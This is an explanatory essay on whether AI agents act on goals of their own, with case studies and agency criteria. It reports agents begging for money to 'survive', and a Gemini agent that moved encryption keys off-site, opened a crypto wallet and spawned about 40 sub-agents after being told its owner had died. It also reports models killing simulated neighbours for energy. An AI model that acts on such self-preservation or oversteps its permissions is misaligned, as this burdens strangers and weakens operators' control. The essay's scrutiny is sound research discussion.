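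According to Tang's explanation of the budget, reposted by the journalist Smith (2026), about 1,000 tokens correspond to $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends an average of 230 a day, so it can run for roughly 13 to 43 days without income. In early September, 173 agents had run out of tokens, while more than 27,000 were running on the platform.

In iLands, an agent that runs out of tokens enters Deep Rest, where it keeps its memories and possessions and can recover. Tang calls tokens "basically metabolism", but an animal that starves to death can't be revived. A closer comparison is a prepaid phone, which stops working until somebody tops it up.

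Some agents didn't put staying awake first. PawLogic describes one that spent most of its earnings on studying and drawing architecture, made almost no money from it, and went dormant. Another agent then spent its own tokens to light a virtual candle for it, and others did the same. A group called Sanctuary pooled tokens to rescue agents about to run out, and when the platform limited daily transfers, the group began recording IOUs.

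The company says it scripted none of this. These stories come from a press release, so they were chosen for being striking, and the architecture student may just have managed its money badly. If the stories are accurate, a shrinking balance is not enough to make every agent save itself.

### Emails asking for work

By September, iLands agents were emailing journalists and researchers around the world. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), also by Smith, describes more than a dozen messages in three days offering to do his research for around $25. One opened by correcting a myth on his website about the origin of the 404 error.

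Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 emails from AI agents in a week. Most asked for money in some form. Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, got a request for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. Mint reports that he declined because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up. Another agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and wrote that the money would help it "survive".

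An agent named Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, had gone 26 days without an order. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Yun's explanation that a shrinking budget makes looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Another agent, Wren, asked a local newspaper on Long Island for $75 for a 700-word article. Wren wrote in its log on 29 September that it had resources for five more days and had earned nothing, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad*.

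The emails are weak evidence that the agents care about surviving. A language model trained on human writing, including appeals for money, can write a similar appeal when its input includes a low balance. The emails also make the danger sound worse than it is, because an agent can recover from Deep Rest.

Tang apologised to Sebo and told him that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". The company did the review itself, but the statement may well be true. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, told Nature that she had not expected agents to look for research partners and knew of none that had found one.

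Even without a directive, the designers and users had a lot of influence over the agents. PawLogic chose the starting balance and what happens when it reaches zero, and the emails came from an iLands address. Tang maintains that the company didn't invent scarcity, because computing costs money. But he also says the company covers much of that cost, so it can make tokens scarcer or more plentiful. Users chose the agents' purposes. The iLands website, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, also features an agent that earned $25 through a programme called First Paycheck. If that programme was already running when the emails went out, the company was encouraging agents to earn money outside the platform, even if it never told one to write to Sebo.

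Some of an agent's initiative may also come from its language model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, suggests that agents write to him because their training data present him as someone to contact about security problems. One of his correspondents described itself as a Claude agent with $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to raise it to $10. If that is true, someone had set the amount and the deadline.

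Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, gave his agent much looser instructions. Fast Company Middle East reports that he gave it a limited credit balance and told it to decide what it wanted to do. It noticed its limited resources, turned to philosophy papers and emailed researchers, including the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Yue took most of a month to come forward as its maker. Shevlin could read the agent's account of its situation but not the instructions Yue had given it.

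### Who kept the iLands agents running

Tang estimates that users buy about 80% of the agents' tokens, according to Inc. Russia. The other 20% may not all come from outside customers, because agents also pay one another. When one agent hires another, the payment transfers tokens between them but doesn't increase their combined running time.

The agents have some outside customers. The iLands website lists a game adventure that sold for $20, two jobs at $25 each, a $100 music licence and a $105 contract. Running costs are so low that an agent that kept the full $25 from one job could run for about 109 days at the average rate of spending.

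But the company chose which successes to display, from a network of more than 77,000 agents. Some buyers may also have been paying for the novelty of dealing with an AI. An agent called Pip, for example, got a paid commission after emailing Shevlin, and the exchange attracted public attention. Novelty can bring in work for one agent, or perhaps a few dozen, but not for the whole network.

Changes in the number of agents support the same conclusion. Mint puts the number of active agents at more than 81,000 on 25 September. In October, Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* ("How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks") put the number above 90,000. By 23 October the company's own count was down to 77,508. That count includes only agents in normal or low-power mode, and by then many agents created in September would have used up their starting tokens unless someone had bought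 them more. Agents running out of tokens is probably the main reason for the fall, although the company may also have removed agents or changed how it counts them.

Lider describes users asking friends to sign up with a code that would help keep an agent active. The reporter tried this with colleagues, friends and a brother, some of whom ignored the request. The reporter's agent, Lelo, ran on a cheap DeepSeek model, which Lider presents as one way that agents try to live longer.

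After the complaints, the company also intervened, adding an unsubscribe link to the emails and starting to review limits on how many the agents could send. Chen conceded that the company couldn't guarantee it would stop agents from behaving maliciously, especially if their users encouraged them to.

### The "owner has died" demonstration

In November 2026 a developer who uses the name Vechen posted on X about an experiment that seemed to remove the owner altogether. OhmyNews reports that he told several AI models, including Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, that their owner had died.

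By Vechen's account, Gemini 4 Neon spent 15 minutes checking its surroundings and found the bank balance and the date the AI subscription would expire. It moved encryption keys to outside storage, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 sub-agents. These entered online contests for AI systems, including one for very small chess programs, and won about $5 in 30 hours. Vechen concluded that the model no longer needed humans.

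He stressed that it had acted without instructions, but he had told the models that they needed nobody's permission. He also ran Gemini through his own software, which lets an agent schedule its own activity and change its own code. An ordinary chatbot has neither that permission nor those abilities. The story of a dead owner and an expiring subscription also gives a model an obvious problem to solve, even if nobody asks it to. The story can't be the whole explanation, though, because the report describes this behaviour in only one of the three models.

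All of this is one developer's claim about a system he partly built, and OhmyNews cites no independent confirmation. If the $5 was real, it shows the agent could earn something, but not that it could cover its running costs. The model and its 40 helpers were evidently running on a subscription that a person had bought.

How the experiment ended is also unclear. OhmyNews reports in Korean that Vechen disconnected the agent from the internet and its cloud service, and that it then stopped working. But the article also quotes him in English, listing the same cuts and the site where the agent earned its money, then adding "and none of it worked". The more natural reading of the quote is that the cuts failed to stop the agent. However, Gemini runs on Google's servers, so the agent could not have continued without a connection. If it did continue, it must have had another route to the model, which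 Google could have closed.

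## Finding out what causes independent behaviour

An agent that does something nobody asked for does not necessarily have a goal of its own, though Vechen drew that sort of conclusion from $5 in contest winnings. Most such acts have more ordinary possible explanations. The agent's instructions may have called for the act without naming it. A language model may be imitating what people do in stories about similar situations. A reflex, meaning a fixed reaction to some input, can look purposeful in the one setting where somebody saw it. A program that chooses partly at random will sometimes do something striking by chance.

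### Five checks

Suppose a language model picks the forager's moves, and the forager heads for food whenever its energy falls below 30. An investigator could test these explanations in the following order:

| Check | With the forager | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the instructions and permissions | Look for "stay alive", or for a task that takes energy | Instruction |
| 2. Remove the survival wording | Call energy "the counter" and say that the run ends at 0, not that the forager dies | Imitation of human text about survival |
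| 3. Change the payoffs | Make food cost 20 units instead of adding 20 | A reflex of approaching food |
| 4. Move the goal | Put the food somewhere else | A fixed route |
| 5. Rerun with different random seeds | Repeat the same situation 50 times | Noise |

The first step is to read the agent's instructions and permissions, because this takes little effort and can be enough to explain the behaviour. Mohammadi and Yavari gave their agents the goal of surviving, so their experiment could not show that models try to survive without being told to. Permissions matter as much as instructions. An agent told to help people will do different things depending on whether it has an email account, a wallet or neither.

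The second check is more informative when the behaviour stops. If the forager ignores food once the word "die" is gone, the wording was at least part of the cause. If it keeps eating, the model may still have recognised a survival story from a counter that runs down to 0. Experimenters can describe the same mechanism in very different words. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation where agents use up a limited budget as they produce text, and explains in a footnote that "survival" is only an analogy. Experimenters could include the same explanation in the agents' prompt.

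The wording of a prompt affects how models talk. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while constrained prompts reduced it in most. The paper concludes that the models were recombining human writing about survival. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only what the models wrote, not what they would give up to keep running.

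Moving the goal and changing the payoffs expose different reflexes. A forager that follows a memorised route will go to where the food used to be. One that turns towards any food in view will find it wherever it is, but will keep eating even after eating starts to reduce its energy.

If the forager heads for food in 48 of 50 reruns, chance is unlikely to explain it. If it does so in only 3, the run the investigator first noticed was unusual, although a rare behaviour still matters if it is dangerous. Checks 2 to 4 also need repeated runs, because they compare how often something happens before and after a change.

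### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to express "deep gratitude" for his contributions to computing. Pike was furious and said so in public. The programmer Simon Willison investigated why a program would write to Pike. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), he traced the email to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. AI Village gives a group of agents computers, a group chat and a goal, and publishes what they do.

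Willison downloaded the transcripts behind the project's replay page and had a coding assistant extract everything about Pike. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness." The agent had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, typed the email over several short sessions, and checked that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. It logged the email as its third act of kindness, after similar emails to the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and began looking for a fourth recipient.

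The first check explains why the agent was thanking strangers. Its task called for kindness, and it had an email account and no rule against sending unsolicited messages. On the same day, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent a thank-you note to an educational non-profit. Because models from two companies did the same odd thing under the same goal, the goal is a more likely cause than a quirk of either model.

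The kindness goal can't be the whole cause, though. Earlier that autumn, Claude agents in the project had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, inventing most of the addresses. Evidently an email account and an open-ended goal were enough to produce unsolicited email.

The instruction also doesn't explain why the agent chose Pike or why it chose email. Nobody specified either choice, so the agent showed some independence within a task that people had set. Rerunning the same day could show whether the agent picks famous programmers every time or picked Pike by chance.

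After the complaints, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited emails and reported that the agents were "switching their approach completely". This was an early impression with no comparison group, but it is what one would expect if instructions were driving the behaviour. Willison first thought that disabling the accounts would be a better remedy than a prompt, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could sign up for another account. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith still thinks it is valuable to watch how agents pursue open-ended goals.

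Willison could reconstruct all this because the transcripts were public, which is not true of the iLands emails.

### Survival behaviour without survival instructions

An experimenter can also leave out the task from the start. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world from the 1990s in which simple creatures compete for food. The prompt described the world and the available actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

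The agents' world was similar to the forager's, with a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and making a copy used 150, while a piece of food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, an agent received a prompt to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, and the route was either safe or crossed a lethal poison zone. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test, with the standard prompt and with one that added "You are a player in a simulation game." It also shows how often they complied with the treasure task.

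| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Compliance, poison | Compliance, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
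| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, which they absorbed from human writing full of reasoning about how to stay alive. But if each model had a single survival instinct of a certain strength, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, gave energy away in 83% of trials, and mostly refused to cross the poison.

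The percentages also rest on very little data. All of them are multiples of one-sixth, and the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, although the paper doesn't give the number. On that reading, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the game prompt. A difference at least that large, in one direction or the other, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three attacks against none, the figure is about 18%. (The paper's text also describes the Flash result the opposite way round from its table.)

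### Whether the wording explains it

The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it uses the language of a survival story. The agent is told that "you die" if energy drops below zero and that it can "attack and kill other agents", and each turn it must describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model trained on thousands of stories about starving people could be imitating them. One agent's message to its victim resembles film dialogue: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

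In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami tried the milder phrases "attack and eliminate" and "attack". They report comparable behaviour but give no figures. This is some evidence that the word "kill" did not cause the behaviour. They do not report testing a version without the word "die", and that test matters more for a claim about survival.

They think the effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o suggests that its aggression in the standard version was genuine. An agent that really wanted to live might well attack less if it learned it was only playing a game. But the standard prompt already describes a grid with coordinates, energy points and a list of permitted moves, which is hard to see as anything but a game. If one extra sentence can remove most of the attacks, GPT-4o may have been following whatever kind of scene the prompt suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both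 prompts, so this explanation doesn't obviously apply to it.

The treasure test has a different problem, which is that an agent may turn back only because it sees that the task is impossible. The models that complied advanced an average of 6.7 squares through the poison, compared with about 13 to 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. A fairer test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die immediately afterwards, like the stone-moving forager in the earlier example, which could place its last stone by spending its last unit of energy. An agent that put survival first would still turn back, but one that cared only about the task would go on.

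The study also reports that agents reproduced without being told to. In a run with plentiful food, which used only GPT-4o-mini, the population grew exponentially, and most agents copied themselves at energy levels near the minimum of 150. However, the prompt listed "reproduce" as one of six possible actions each turn. Once an agent had enough energy, choosing from the list at random would lead it to reproduce after about six turns on average. Without a comparison with random choice, the growth isn't evidence of a drive to reproduce.

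The study makes direct instruction an unlikely explanation for the attacks but does not rule out imitation. Masumori and Ikegami partly agree, since they trace the behaviour to human text and say it is not yet clear whether it reflects real goals or pattern matching. A tendency that came from human text could still be stable, and people who deploy such agents would have to deal with it either way.

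### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the two-agent test. The nearest follow-up is *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 50 GPT-4o-mini agents at a time in a modified Sugarscape, with ten random seeds for each combination of grid size and food supply. Food was so scarce that at most about a fifth of the agents survived. Even so, attacks made up less than 5% of all decisions, and agents with a neighbour they could attack did so 1.2% of the time. This agrees with the 2025 study, in which GPT-4o-mini didn't attack either, but neither result shows whether GPT-4o's 83% would be replicated.

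The follow-up also shows that the first check, reading the instructions, can mislead. Genetic difference accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in attack decisions, even though the prompt told agents that genetic difference between neighbours makes them more aggressive. Reading the instructions can suggest a possible cause, which researchers can then test by removing the relevant sentence.

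Moroni and colleagues found that agents attacked slightly more often when attacking would gain them more than foraging, 1.41% of the time compared with 1.03% otherwise. They take this as a sign that agents estimate their neighbours' strength, since no agent could see how much sugar another held. But a simpler rule, attacking when one's own store is large, might produce part of the effect, because each agent knew its own store and an agent with a large store is usually richer than its neighbours.

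Other experiments leave similar doubts. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) gave its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents no advice on strategy or survival, but the agents still die if their food runs out. Lu and colleagues opened their main prompt by announcing a "scenario simulation requiring a strategic planning", so their models may also have been playing a part. Reports of language models resisting shutdown need the same checks.

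### Measuring independence in bits

All these checks compare explanations for a particular behaviour. Another approach measures how much of a system's behaviour comes from inside it. In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues tentatively proposed measuring how much a system's present state helps to predict its next one, for an observer who already knows the history of its surroundings.

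The measure uses entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Then

autonomy = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment and present state)

The vertical bar means "given". In information theory this difference is the conditional mutual information between the two states. For systems with only two states, on and off, it is easy to work out:

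| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the present state too | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex that switches on whenever the light was on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock that alternates between on and off | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Clock that fails to switch one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

The environment fully determines what the reflex does, so its own state adds nothing. Nothing predicts the coin, including its last result. The surroundings reveal nothing about the clock, but its present state reveals everything. (This assumes that the clock was equally likely to start on or off. An observer who knew how it started, and counted the steps, would have no uncertainty left to remove.)

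So the measure separates independence from both reflex and noise, which is more than Walter's idea of free will as unpredictability could do. But a clock can score the maximum, and it is plainly not an agent in any interesting sense. A switch jammed in an unknown position also scores a full bit, because its present state predicts its next one perfectly. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a later summary of the work, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the jammed switch perfectly retains one piece of information, its position.

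Independence is therefore not enough for agency. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) builds partly on this work and starts from the view that an agent must act, perceive and pursue goals. The clock perceives nothing and has no goal. Biehl offers mathematical definitions of action and perception but leaves the pursuit of goals for others to define.

The formula can also give too low a score when a system changes its surroundings. If the clock controls a lamp that is its whole environment, an observer who knows the lamp's history can work out the clock's next state. The clock's score then drops from 1 bit to 0, although it runs exactly as before. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed in an earlier working paper that, for a system with full control over its environment, the observer should ignore the environment's history and measure only how well one state of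 the system predicts the next. This brings the clock's score back to 1 bit.

Most agents fall between these extremes. The forager removes food by eating it, and the remaining food then affects where the forager goes. If an investigator knows how the two influence each other, a causal version of the measure can separate some of their effects. It can't do this when the system and its environment act only in combination. For example, a lamp might change state whenever somebody presses its button. Given all the presses, the lamp's present state removes the one remaining bit of uncertainty about its next state, so the lamp scores 1 even though its next state depends just as much on the button.

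The numbers would be very hard to obtain for a language-model agent, because its memory can be in too many states to count. The idea is still useful for deciding what belongs to the environment. Much of what Adam and Eve had stored at Spore.fun was conversation with people, and an observer who knew those conversations might have found the agents' posts much less independent.

### Agent or device

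The autonomy measure leaves out what a system is trying to do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses this with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People predict some things, such as a falling stone, from physical laws, and others, such as an animal, by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. The paper accordingly compares two hypotheses about a system. A "device" follows rules that link its inputs to its outputs, while an "agent" picks actions that serve a goal. The hypothesis that better predicts the observed behaviour becomes more probable.

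Suppose an investigator moves the forager's food five times and notes its first step each time. On the agent hypothesis, the forager wants the food and usually takes the best step towards it, so the observed step has a probability of 0.8. On the device hypothesis, the forager takes no notice of where the food is, so each of the four directions has a probability of 0.25. If all five steps go towards the food, the evidence favours "agent" by

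(0.8 / 0.25)^5 = 3.2^5 ≈ 336 to 1

Starting from even odds, the probability of "agent" is about 99.7%. With four right steps and one wrong one, the odds would be only 28 to 1, or about 96.6%, if the remaining 0.2 probability under the agent hypothesis is split equally among the other three directions.

However, the figure of 336 comes from a comparison with a very weak device hypothesis, and it counts against only that hypothesis. Another device hypothesis could be that the forager turns towards any food it sees. That rule also gives each observed step a probability of about 0.8, so the odds fall to 1 to 1, and more moves of the same kind would not change them.

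Orseau and colleagues reduced this problem by considering many devices at once. Their test system was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices included every possible rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever lies directly ahead, about 10^14 rules in all. Their agents each wanted one of the four balloons. The method averages over all the rules on one side and all the goals on the other, allowing for some mistakes:

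| What the triangle did | Result |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gave stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple rules would rarely have led there. The method classed the random walk as a device only because agent and device are its only options. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. The method classed it as an agent when the hypothesis allowed goals to change, and favoured "device" when the hypothesis did not.

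Classifying a system as an agent doesn't show how it works inside. Orseau and his co-authors mention a network in the Go program AlphaGo that can play well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would require mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. On their view, whether something is an agent depends partly on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

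The method would be hard to apply to language-model agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and his co-authors tested it only in small grid worlds. To decide whether GPT-4o attacked in order to survive, an investigator would have to consider whether it was instead a device that "writes what a character in such a story would do", and nobody has a short formula for such a device.

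### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They see a problem in judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, so it might pass for an agent whose goal is to stop the flow, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

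Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will try to go left.

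An investigator can also change the ice without changing the cheese. Suppose the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Trying to go right then gives it a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, and trying to go left gives it a 0.70 chance. A mouse that acts in order to get the cheese should learn to head away from it, while one with a reflex to approach cheese will keep heading right and mostly miss. Changing the ice therefore reveals the reflex, which moving the cheese could not do.

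The mouse has to know about the change, either from repeated trials or in some other way, or its failure to adapt isn't evidence against agency. The investigator also has to decide what counts as the system. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't, because nothing changes it after training.

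By that standard, a forager with fixed habits from past selection isn't an agent, even though selection would change its descendants if the world changed. Van Hateren's forager does better because it makes larger changes to its own walk when its meals become rare, and it may find a habit that suits the new conditions.

Language-model agents fit this division less neatly. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, like a finished policy, but the agents may adapt at once if the investigator tells them in the prompt that left and right have been swapped. A programmer could fake this with a rule for reversed controls, so the investigator should try changes that nobody is likely to have prepared for.

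The same test would help explain the Sugarscape attacks. The experimenter could keep the scene and the word "die", but tell the agents that killing a neighbour now uses up 5 units of energy and yields none. An agent that attacked to live longer would then have no reason to attack. If GPT-4o still attacked in most trials, survival would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

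## Criteria for agency

If someone ran that test and GPT-4o stopped attacking as soon as killing a neighbour reduced its energy, this would be good evidence that it had attacked in order to keep running. People could still disagree about whether this was GPT-4o's own goal, because they disagree about what agency requires.

The main answers are easier to compare if each has to judge the same four systems:

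- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than 20°C and off when it is warmer.
- The fixed forager follows one rule from its designer, which is to step towards the nearest food whenever its energy is below 30.
- The learning forager starts by moving at random. It gets a reward for eating and gradually learns which moves lead to food.
- The language-model agent has an email account, a stored memory and a balance that pays for its computing. Its instructions tell it to earn its running costs, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

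All four are agents in the engineering sense.

### Acting for reasons

In the classic philosophical account, from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a person acts when her reasons cause what she does, and a reason combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, someone who presses a switch because she wants light and believes the switch works the lamp has acted, but someone whose arm jerks into the switch has not.

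Davidson includes causes because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man might know that his aunt pays him for visits, and want the money, but visit her because he is fond of her. Both reasons fit the visit, and Davidson explains the difference by saying that only his fondness caused it. Language-model agents raise the same problem. An agent's log may record that it emailed a philosopher to raise money, but the email could have had another cause, such as training data full of letters to philosophers.

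Whether such an agent has beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it has them on a wide range of accounts. These agents store their information and plans as sentences, which steer their behaviour much as beliefs and desires steer a person's. One theory holds that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, and these agents fit it almost literally because their inner language is English. The paper concedes that a theory that ties belief to the inner workings of human minds might exclude them.

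*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) raises another doubt: a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. If its apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question, they hardly count as beliefs. The paper treats this as largely an empirical question, and some of the evidence supports the doubt. In Sugarscape, adding one sentence about a game to the prompt appeared to stop most of GPT-4o's attacks, although there were few trials.

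The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts a test of belief that helps with the simpler systems. A system's information counts as belief only if the system can combine it with other information and different desires, and revise it in light of evidence. The thermostat fails because its temperature reading only controls the heater. The fixed forager fails for the same reason.

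The learning forager is a closer case. The simplest kind learns one number for each move in each situation, and that number combines where the move leads with how good the result is. If food became poisonous, this forager couldn't use its knowledge of where food lies to avoid it, and would have to learn all its moves again. A forager would have something more like a belief if it learned a map of its world and kept the map separate from the value of what was on it, because it could then change its behavior at once.

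Davidson himself raised the best-known objection to his view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it, and this thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Something similar could happen to a program if its log recorded a desire to save money and a belief that shutting down would save it, and these notes made the log so long that the program crashed. For behaviour to be intentional, the reasons have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers have never agreed on what that way is.

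The view is also demanding. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) object that criteria requiring beliefs and desires exclude most animals. Davidson accepted a similar exclusion, later arguing that a creature without language has no beliefs. Oddly, this implies that a language-model agent might be able to act while a cat could not.

### What predicts the behaviour

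Daniel Dennett, whose idea Orseau and his co-authors turned into a test, gives a criterion that does not depend on what is inside the system. His "intentional stance" means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. He held that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to find. People already judge one another this way, without inspecting each other's brains.

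*Can AI systems have free will?* argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps the only way to explain it, that is at least good evidence that it is one. This is its answer to critics who may object that machines are really just mechanisms and that calling them agents is only a useful way of talking. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* asks who could say when a system that behaves "as if" it had intentions really has them.

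Under the stance, a system counts as an agent only if describing its goals adds something to a simpler description. For a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder" predicts exactly what "the heater comes on below 20°C" predicts, and the second description is simpler. Dung excludes pocket calculators on similar grounds. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a limiting case, but his account does not require it. Describing the fixed forager's goals also adds nothing, since its designer's one-line rule predicts every step it takes.

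The learning forager is different, for the same reason as the network in AlphaGo. In a world of 30 by 30 squares with 100 levels of energy, it can be in 90,000 situations even if the food always lies in the same places. A list of its learned moves would have 90,000 entries, but someone could predict most of them just from knowing that it gets to food before it runs out of energy. The list for the language-model agent would be far longer, so anyone trying to predict its next emails has little choice but to think of it as trying to earn money.

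This account has trouble with two systems that behave alike for different reasons. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. It would talk as sensibly as a person, so the intentional stance would predict its behaviour just as well, but it seems to understand nothing. Dennett's defenders can reply that no such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. This reply leaves open whether behaviour alone would be enough for agency if somebody could build the machine.

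### Learning what leads to what

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does. He builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought action requires learning. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck whenever its visual system registers one. It learns this partly because that visual state tends to occur when red pellets are present, and for Dretske this makes the pecking an action.

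Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also learns to respond to internal states that correlate with features of the world, such as pandas. But it pursues no goal. Its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must track how the system's outputs change its later inputs and must favour good results over a whole episode. The learning forager shows how this can work. Suppose food worth a reward of 1 lies two steps away, and the first step earns nothing. After each move, the forager raises or lowers its estimate of that move's value by half of this error:

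reward + 0.9 × (value of the best next move) − (present value of this move)

Both values start at 0, and they change as follows each time the forager takes the route:

| Run | Value of first step | Value of second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

On the first run, only the second step gains value, because only that step led straight to food. On the second run, the first step gains value because it leads to the second. If a crumb worth 0.3 lay right beside the starting point, the forager would have learned to pass it up by the third run. The forager takes the first step because of what it makes possible, even though that step never earns a reward itself, and this is what Butlin means by having a goal.

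On this view, neither the thermostat nor the fixed forager is an agent, because neither learned its rule. Butlin says the same of a robot whose programmer gave it an efficient route through a maze. A program that plans far ahead is not an agent either if its designer supplied its whole model of the world, so the stone-moving forager might plan a hundred steps ahead and still not be one. The learning forager gradually becomes an agent as its learning explains more of its behavior. It remains an agent if its learning is then switched off, though by the standard of Kenton and colleagues it generally would not.

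Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during training their predictions don't affect the text they see next. He suggested in 2022 that a chatbot could overcome this if it could predict how a user would respond and judge which conversations were going well, because it could then choose its words for their later effects. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models on multi-step tasks, so systems built on those models probably qualify as agents.

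Earning money may not be the goal of an agent told to cover its own costs. On Butlin's account, an agent's goals come from whatever its training favoured, which may have been finishing tasks to somebody's satisfaction. The instruction to cover its costs would then serve more as information about what counts as success this time than as a goal. Earning would more plausibly be a goal of the agent's own if it had learned over several weeks which offers brought in money.

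Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design might serve as well as learning. Butlin replies that thermostats and some plants would then be agents, but he calls this reply unsatisfying and grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument. He also accepts its strange consequence that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have learned nothing.

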